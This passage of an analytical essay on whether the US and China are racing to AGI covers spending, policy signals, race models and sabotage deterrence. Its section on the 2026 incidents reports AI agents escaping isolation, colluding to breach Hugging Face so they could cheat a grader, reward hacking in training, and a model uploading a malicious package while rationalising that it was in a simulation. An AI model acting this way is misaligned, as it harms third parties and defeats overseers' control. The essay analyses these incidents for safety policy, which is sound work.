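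National totals show a similar gap, though its size is uncertain. The USCC cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the four American companies spent at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America had put China's total for the year at up to $98 billion. The American lead is about nine to one on the first estimate and less than four to one on the second. The lower figure for China may well be too low, because the commission's list of the providers behind it doesn't mention ByteDance, TikTok's owner and one of the country's biggest AI spenders.

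This modest spending could reflect different priorities, as people who doubt that China is racing believe, or it could mean that Chinese companies can't buy what they want. At a Johns Hopkins University debate reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who favours chip controls, quoted DeepSeek's chief as saying that money had "never been the problem" and that the bans on advanced chips were. Such a company might race as hard as OpenAI if it could get the chips. The commission's researchers leave open whether China chose its approach or had to adopt it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on computing power. That could be true whether China has no wish to race or wants to but can't yet.

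Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, puts "general" first and means something closer to "general-purpose AI". In Chinese documents it refers to AI that is useful across many fields, not necessarily AI with human-level intelligence. An American who reads every mention of it as "AGI" will mistake documents about factory software for evidence of a race.

Several prominent Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. Like Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, he thinks true AGI has to interact with the physical world through a body. If they are right, putting AI into robots and factories might be the better route to AGI, even though it looks like an alternative to pursuing it.

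### What the Chinese government is doing

A state-directed race would probably leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Several signs would point to a Chinese AGI project today, especially if they appeared together:

- The government takes chips from competing companies and puts them to work on one training programme.
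- Party or state documents make AGI a national goal, with a budget, a deadline and somebody in charge.
- The best laboratories stop publishing their models, and their researchers drop out of sight.
- China acquires every advanced foreign chip it can, even at the expense of its own chipmakers.

Pooled computing power would be the strongest sign of a government-led project, because companies would not give scarce chips to a rival unless forced to. Liu found no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power, but Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and the state subsidises access to existing AI models. Amadori and colleagues also cite a government investment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, as a sign of Beijing's growing interest. That figure comes from a five-year plan by Bank of China, a state-owned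 commercial bank, to finance companies throughout the AI industry. The sum is large, but lending to hundreds of firms is quite different from funding a single government project like the Manhattan Project.

Official Chinese documents treat AI mainly as a way to make the economy more productive. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the most complete statement of national strategy, sets targets for using AI in science, industry and public services but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's chief economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal (Chan 2026).

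China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, but the wording sets no target and doesn't commit the government to any path. Xi Jinping has sometimes used more ambitious language. In October 2018, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts, he told a study session that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". That is clearly a competitive aim, but he said this four years before ChatGPT existed, and "core AI technologies" covers chips and software as well as any future AGI.

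In their article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and see current methods as a promising step that will probably fall short. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also think it is unclear whether the top leaders would want AGI as usually defined. They point to an April 2025 law that promised private businesses stronger rights, which would be odd if the state were preparing to take over the AI industry.

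Chinese companies' release of open models is harder to reconcile with a race for military dominance. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the strongest models in the world, and let anyone download and modify it. A government that thought such a model was a step towards disarming its rivals would be unlikely to let a company give it away. But releasing models openly also wins foreign users and puts pressure on American companies' prices, so a country that was behind might allow it for a while and then stop.

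There are some hints that China may become more secretive about AI. Reuters reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or be detained as bargaining chips. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. By 10 November, however, China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, according to a bulletin listed on the USCC's *Research* page. The commission described the rules as a new tool in the technology competition with the United States. They might be leverage against Washington's years of chip restrictions, or the beginning of real secrecy. Secrecy would become the more likely explanation if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their best models at home as well as abroad.

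Beijing has also been willing to turn away American chips. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger this caused among American security experts. The Chinese government then summoned Nvidia to explain a suspected security risk in its chips, but the company denied there was one. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected Beijing to ban the chips from government and defence purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency. A country trying to reach AGI within two or three years would want the chips now. China's behaviour makes more sense if its leaders expect a long competition and worry most about depending on Americans.

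China could be running a secret project, though Hendrycks's argument that nobody could hide an American AGI project applies there too, since the work would need vast amounts of chips and electricity and many of the country's best-known researchers. A more serious worry is that the government may not need its own project, because the Communist Party could take control of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's work if either company came close to AGI by itself. The lack of state direction in 2026 is evidence against a race that year, but only limited reassurance about what would happen after a breakthrough.

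### Chinese proposals for governing AI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think China's interest in AI safety is real enough to build on. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and a 2024 Party resolution proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025, Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to Western countries' AI safety institutes. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance that called for common technical standards and safe, controllable AI.

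China gives up little by making these proposals. A country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, and common standards could favour Chinese products. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats cheap, downloadable models and new international institutions as parts of the same Chinese effort to set international rules. The proposals are therefore poor evidence that Chinese leaders fear AGI, but a government secretly about to win a race to AGI would have less reason to press for such rules.

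Washington has done little to find out how serious they are. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research centre, on its export blacklist. American officials can cite censorship in Chinese models and Chinese companies' influence on surveillance standards as reasons for limiting contact.

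### How far behind China was at the end of 2026

The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026, and American companies had stronger unreleased models. The gap had narrowed sharply in 2025. The USCC found that in early 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a widely used index of model performance, at about a quarter of the price. By August, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, another comparison of leading models, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

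Chinese companies have come this close with much less computing power. By the commission's figures, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, the largest American training run it lists for 2025. Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, about 3% as many. DeepSeek and others made up part of the difference with efficient designs, some of which American developers now use.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that catching up may be easier than moving ahead, so a country that stays a few months behind might not be able to take the lead. But if the American lead is only a few months, Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a two-year lead on safety is unlikely to work, even if China never decides to race.

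Who appears to be ahead depends on the measure. American Affairs argues that Americans judge the contest by tests of frontier models, the size of data centres and progress towards AGI, and rarely by the standards that matter to China. Chinese manufacturers have often started with cheap, adequate products and gone on to dominate a market. The commission's researchers describe how the same might happen in AI as free models spread through factories and robots, producing data that no American laboratory can easily obtain and that improves the next models. Export controls on chips do little to interrupt that process. But this reasoning supports concern about industry and trade much more than a rush to build AGI.

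American chip policy has changed direction several times, which makes the gap hard to predict. The Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in October 2022, partly because some officials believed that whoever reached AGI first would keep the lead permanently. The Trump administration planned to drop Biden's rule limiting AI chip exports worldwide, let H20 sales resume and later allowed sales of the much stronger H200 under certain conditions. It then tightened controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they could not import.

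These changes also matter for judging Chinese intentions. While export controls limit chip purchases, nobody can tell from China's spending how much computing power its companies want. A long period of freely available chips would have been a better test. If Chinese companies had then bought as many chips as their American rivals and concentrated them in giant training runs, the view that they have different goals would look wrong.

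### Could talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, likewise called the idea of an AI arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in an essay collection covered by Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge, which announced the collection, says the idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because it narrows what governments think they can do.

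American talk of a race might convince Chinese leaders that there is one and that they must not lose it. It might also lead Washington to restrict chip exports. Beijing would respond by building its own supply, which American hawks could then cite as proof that China was racing.

American talk of a race could also weaken advocates of caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring the United States in a race for global dominance. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but American advocates of regulation face the same problem. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation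 on AI rules, an industry-funded group accused him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

The missile gap is also a warning that arming against an imaginary lead may help create a real one. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in 1961, but by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one, since the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet politics also played a part.

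In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo sees American efforts to slow Chinese AI as a risk in themselves, because they could lead to conflict and ruin the chance of a global framework for safety. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that there is no race and that one wouldn't be worth running. The second argument would matter even if China did begin to race.

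Ó hÉigeartaigh sees a different danger, that the two governments never agree about what is at stake. Some Americans already push for a race because they expect superintelligence, while others find that fanciful but support many of the same measures because AI matters for ordinary competition. He asks whether mutual assured destruction would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. A Chinese official who thinks of AI as something like electricity might not realise how threatening a new data centre looks to an American who expects it to produce superintelligence. This misunderstanding could cause a crisis even if neither side were racing.

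Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, yet Chinese policy in 2026 still centred on putting AI to use. This weakens the case for a self-fulfilling race, because talk alone seems to have had a limited effect. Chinese leaders may have discounted it as politics or salesmanship, much as the American intelligence official discounted Altman's story about a Chinese project. They might also start to race for reasons other than American talk, for instance if an American model showed abilities that frightened their generals.

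China would find a government-led American project harder to dismiss. Such a project would involve a vote in Congress to fund it, a merger of the leading laboratories and a declared aim of building AGI first. Americans would treat most of these as proof of a race if they saw them in China.

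## Does racing make loss of control more likely?

Most opponents of a race to AGI believe it would make people more likely to lose control of the AI they build. Aschenbrenner thinks the right kind of race would make this less likely, by giving the winner time to be careful. No government has run a race to AGI, so nobody can check either claim directly. The evidence consists of arguments about incentives, a mathematical model from 2013 and, since the summer of 2026, detailed accounts of tests in which leading companies temporarily lost control of their models.

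### How a race could raise the risk

The simplest claim is that a race leaves less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer's safety range extends up to the most capable system it could build or release safely. Its capability frontier is the most capable system it has built. Safety research extends the range, and ordinary research advances the frontier. If the frontier is about to pass the end of the range, the developer has to notice and stop. A race makes the frontier advance faster and makes stopping harder.

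People who favour racing answer that better models could do safety research. If AI systems did most of that research, the months available for it would matter less than the amount of computing power. A government that doubled the pace by doubling its chips could give safety researchers as much computing power per generation of models as they had before. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers in a fierce race to use the extra AI labour to make models more capable.

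The objection about time therefore depends partly on a second claim, that racing moves money, chips and people away from safety. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a news report that it never kept the promise. Competition may not have been the reason, and Congress could give a safety budget legal protection that a company's pledge lacks. But the commission's 2024 recommendation did not ask for such a budget.

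The third problem is secrecy, because a developer that hides its methods from rivals may also hide what it has learned about controlling its models. That is shortsighted if an uncontrolled system would endanger everyone, since each country would then want whoever finishes first to know how to control its system. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on research on control. A state programme would probably be more secretive than companies, which publish some of their safety work and whose employees change jobs.

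Finally, a race may reward the least cautious developer. Rendall and colleagues cite the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people independently decide whether to take a step and any one of them can take it. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 41%. This risk exists without a race, but a race increases it if developers who skip precautions move faster.

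Precautions don't always slow a developer down. A model that cheats on its tasks is a poor product, so a company has commercial reasons to fix it. Those reasons are weaker for a failure that is very unlikely but catastrophic, because a company can sell a model for years before such a failure happens.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

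The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.0. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its safety to 0.3. The follower would then have to give up all its precautions to draw level, which would make disaster certain if it won, so it has nothing to gain. The leader therefore wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

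In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With half the enmity, the example's lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied what happens when teams know less about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2 and the enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
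|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, the risk rises as they learn more. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little on average from cutting corners, because it may be too far ahead to need to or too far behind for it to help, while one that knows its rival is close has much more reason to take the risk. The zero in the table is a borderline case, though. If the maximum capability were 1 instead of 2, so that skill mattered less compared with risk-taking, two teams with no information would have a 50% chance of disaster.

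This result conflicts with arguments that governments should reveal their progress. Kreps thinks openness would prevent fatal misjudgements, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it would make sabotage less likely to start a war. But in the 2013 model, teams can't attack a rival or agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust. They also find that when enmity is low and skill matters little, openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Their warning applies best to rivals who have no way to agree on restraint and learn that they are nearly level.

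Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version. With two fully informed teams, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to about 23%. The paper doesn't cover enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but some people do think that way. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that, to avoid falling behind, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

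The model assumes that taking risks helps a team finish first, so it can't prove that racing is dangerous. It is more useful for showing how that danger depends on the size of the lead and the hostility between the teams.

### When would a leader slow down?

One result supports Aschenbrenner, who expects a country with a two-year lead to use some of that time for safety. The leader in the model becomes safer as its lead grows, but it knows exactly how far ahead it is and how much danger each shortcut adds.

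Katzke and Futerman describe a more realistic decision, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares mainly about its own survival would go ahead.

The same government could also consider a pause. If six more months of safety work would cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 5%, the pause would be worthwhile only if it gave China less than about a 5% chance of reaching AGI first. The total risk would fall to about 7% if that chance were 2%, but rise to nearly 13% if it were 8%. A large lead therefore makes a pause more attractive, as Aschenbrenner says, but the decision depends on differences of a few percentage points that no intelligence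 agency could estimate reliably.

The lead is hard to measure because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, and tests of it are often inaccurate. Public models are an incomplete guide because companies keep stronger ones to themselves. The leader can also lose its lead without noticing if spies copy its model.

The leader's attitude to uncertainty matters too. A president who assumed, as Kuiken urged his colleagues to, that China might make surprising progress at any time would never feel far enough ahead to stop, but a president who ignored that advice might pause for six months when the real lead was only three months.

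Aschenbrenner could reply that a country without a lead doesn't have the option to slow down. That is true if no agreement with the rival is possible, but a country with a lead won't necessarily use it to slow down.

### One government project or several companies

*Racing to the Precipice* seems to favour a single American project. Adding teams increases the risk in most versions of the model, and Armstrong and colleagues think persuading groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

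A merger would also lengthen the American lead over the nearest rival. The leading American company might be only weeks ahead of another American company but months ahead of the Chinese. A merged American project would therefore have, in principle, more time to spend on safety.

But China might mind losing to the US government much more than losing to a company. The model gives every team the same enmity, but its formula is easy to extend so that enmity varies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival whose enmity is 0.2, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese rival whose enmity is 0.5. It could maintain a safety level of 0.5 against the first and 0.8 against the second, so the American rival limits it to 0.5. A merger removes that rival and allows 0.8. If the merger also doubles China's enmity to 1, however, the safety level falls to 0.4, below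 the original 0.5. The effect of a merger on safety therefore depends on how Beijing reacts.

The size of a national project matters as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that by the end of 2027 such a project could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would be roughly 400 times the amount used for Grok 4, the largest American training run the commission listed for 2025. In Carlsmith's terms, this would be an enormous jump in the capability frontier. Supporters of a dash could expect it to put the United States far ahead, but researchers would have had no models of intermediate size on which to test their control methods unless the project deliberately built some.

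Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought argued that rival companies would expose one another's wrongdoing. Rivals may also help one another find accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find incidents it had missed. A single project could have fixed such a problem everywhere at once, but it would have had no competitor's disclosure to guide its search.

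### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies were competing for customers and investors, so the incidents are evidence about control and haste in general but do not show what a state programme would do.

The best independent account of the OpenAI incident is Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood, an AI safety organisation, produced it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent, or running copy of a model, from the others. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and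 about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they wanted to find out how the automatic grader worked so that they could cheat it. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and against the rules but joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help their peers. The agents were not seeking power, but the incident shows that a large group of them can cooperate for days on something their developer never wanted, even for a goal as trivial as passing a test.

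OpenAI had several warnings, according to its own technical report:

- In May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the tests, but they decided not to stop them.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked a shared system offline, staff found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July.

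The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Resuming the tests within two days looks hasty. OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, but it doesn't blame competition in its report. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered, so poor communication may explain as much as hurry does.

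OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during the main model's training. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, and cheating sometimes earned the reward. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. METR and Redwood could not check this explanation because their inquiry excluded the causes in training and they could not run the main model. The Decoder reported that METR separately called for independent investigations of root causes, in which investigators could run the models involved and examine training data.

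Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July, and the company later found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions said the models had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

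Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

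The company's checks before release had not detected a problem this severe. That weakens the case for using a lead to work on safety, because a developer that can't detect the danger won't know when to slow down.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers the closest thing to direct evidence about haste. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults, some of which let a model earn rewards by cheating. To test the effects of such faults, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The production models did not misbehave to the same degree.

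Speed could plausibly lead to faulty training, and faulty training to dangerous behaviour. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to its incidents, but it has not shown that they did. The experiment used a far higher concentration of bad environments than normal training, and the September assessment found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The freeze is also evidence that a company can slow part of its work during a commercial race, although Anthropic did so only after its review system had fallen behind.

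Both companies made changes after the incidents. Anthropic paused some tests and riskier training, then added monitors that can block escape attempts in real time. It also required outside testers to verify that their environments were sealed. OpenAI stopped all work on the research model and its derivatives. It extended the automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, and now expects staff to pause an experiment if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers could soon review Anthropic's internal systems much as its own staff could.

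These measures take time, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic wants to put safety before speed in its own work, and it also wants the whole industry to slow down, which it says requires governments and companies to coordinate.

Government control would not by itself have prevented such accidents. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a state body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute could tell the public what had happened, which would be much harder for a secret AGI project.

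## Would threats of sabotage prevent a war or start one?

The deterrence plan called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and Katzke and Futerman's case against a dash for AGI both assume that China would be willing to attack an American project before it gave the United States an advantage. Several researchers at RAND, a think tank with a long history in nuclear strategy, doubt this, and some of them think MAIM would make a war more likely.

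### Would China attack at all?

In the early 1960s, American presidents twice considered destroying a rival's nuclear weapons or weapons plants before they were ready, but held back. In 1963 John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme, or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid might have hit the wrong plant.

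The other case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they became operational, but an air force general warned Kennedy that a strike would probably leave some intact. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

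These cases suggest that leaders hesitate when an attack might fail or lead to a nuclear war. But the United States was much stronger than either rival and could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A Chinese government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have far more to fear from waiting. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. More recently, Israel carried out preventive strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States did the same to Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons.

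In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash suppose that AGI would transform the balance of power and ask whether states would go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. They set out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. They are among the most sceptical writers on the subject, while Hendrycks and his co-authors are among the most worried.

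In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) sums up the RAND research as finding that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI will change the world may also give them a reason to attack, while keeping quiet will leave them unprepared.

Chinese leaders do not yet seem to expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr says that by most reports Chinese experts do not expect one.

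Mueller argues that fear alone would not lead China to attack, because it would also have to decide that attacking was a good idea. It might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive research, then copy the results and put them to use faster than they did, in which case wrecking American laboratories would destroy work it hoped to steal. It might also doubt that Washington could make effective use of AGI built by a private company.

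Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties, and an attack on that scale could bring nuclear retaliation. Some smaller attacks would carry little or no such risk, though nobody knows in advance how large an attack would provoke retaliation. A preventive attack is therefore more likely to look like an unexplained failure at a data centre than a large military strike.

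### Would nuclear deterrents survive advanced AI?

China would have much less reason to attack if its nuclear weapons would still protect it from an American superintelligence. James Fearon argues in the same collection that they would. His example is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country could not have resisted a great power without a strong ally. Now the United States can't safely invade it because it has nuclear weapons, and making the American economy ten times larger with AGI would not change that.

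Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can still win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this situation, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and buried warheads at the same moment. If the enemy had 200 launchers and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13%. Even at 99.9% for each launcher, at least one would survive about 18% of the time.

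The enemy could make the task harder still. Besides decoys, Fearon suggests command systems with no outside connections and codes kept on paper. He also passes on the idea of moving submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai to protect them from AI that can detect them in the oceans. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory in advance, perhaps along drug traffickers' routes. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

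This argument is weakest on timing. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any single weapon than about a country that can keep inventing and fielding new ones faster than its rivals can respond. A countermeasure that takes five years to build doesn't help against a weapon that arrives in two. Fearon replies in effect that the attacker also needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by organisations that disagree with one another. That should slow the attacker, but it doesn't guarantee the defender will keep up.

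Some of Fearon's countermeasures are alarming. If great powers hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities, they would still deter each other, but a war could start by mistake in many more ways. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

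If Fearon is right, a dash would not bring a decisive military advantage, so the second premise of the case for one is false and the danger MAIM is meant to prevent does not exist. But his reasoning might not reassure the Chinese general staff.

### What MAIM needs in order to work

Suppose, then, that leaders do come to fear a rival's superintelligence. For the threat of sabotage to restrain them, four conditions have to hold:

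- Rivals notice a dangerous project while they can still act.
- Both sides roughly agree on what makes a project dangerous.
- Sabotage can stop the project, or delay it for long enough to matter.
- The government behind the project believes that its rivals would go through with it.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, used a longer checklist of this kind in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He credits Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang with recognizing that states won't do nothing while a rival builds superintelligence, but he thinks their plan has trouble meeting each of the four conditions.

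### Noticing a project in time

Satellites can find a large data centre, and trade records can show who is buying chips. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and can't be seen from outside. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because its makers needed much less hardware than American companies used.

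A government that can't clearly see its rival's progress in AI may make either of two mistakes. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China is close to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a real breakthrough and be dominated. The second mistake looks worse to a government that believes in superintelligence, so it will be inclined to attack on thin evidence. Arnold points out that its rival knows this and may attack first.

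Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept inspections, because each would want to prove that its projects didn't warrant an attack. They also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice.

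Abecassis thinks the argument about inspections is circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to get its rival to accept inspections, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as ordinary businesses, but its rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

He has a point, although inspections might also come from ordinary negotiation. Outsiders would find it very difficult to monitor AI projects without inspections, because even developers don't always know what their own systems are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would have had a harder job.

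### Agreeing on what is dangerous

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear missile in flight. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. For example, if it added 10% to its computing power every month, it would have about three times as much after a year, but no single month would stand out.

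Abecassis adds that useful and dangerous abilities develop together. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend that. Companies can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A red line broad enough to cover these possibilities would also cover many commercial products.

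Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which is fully autonomous AI research, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney's later review of the debate adds the example of NATO, which doesn't specify what a Russian drone or jet would have to do before a member shot it down, but the uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful.

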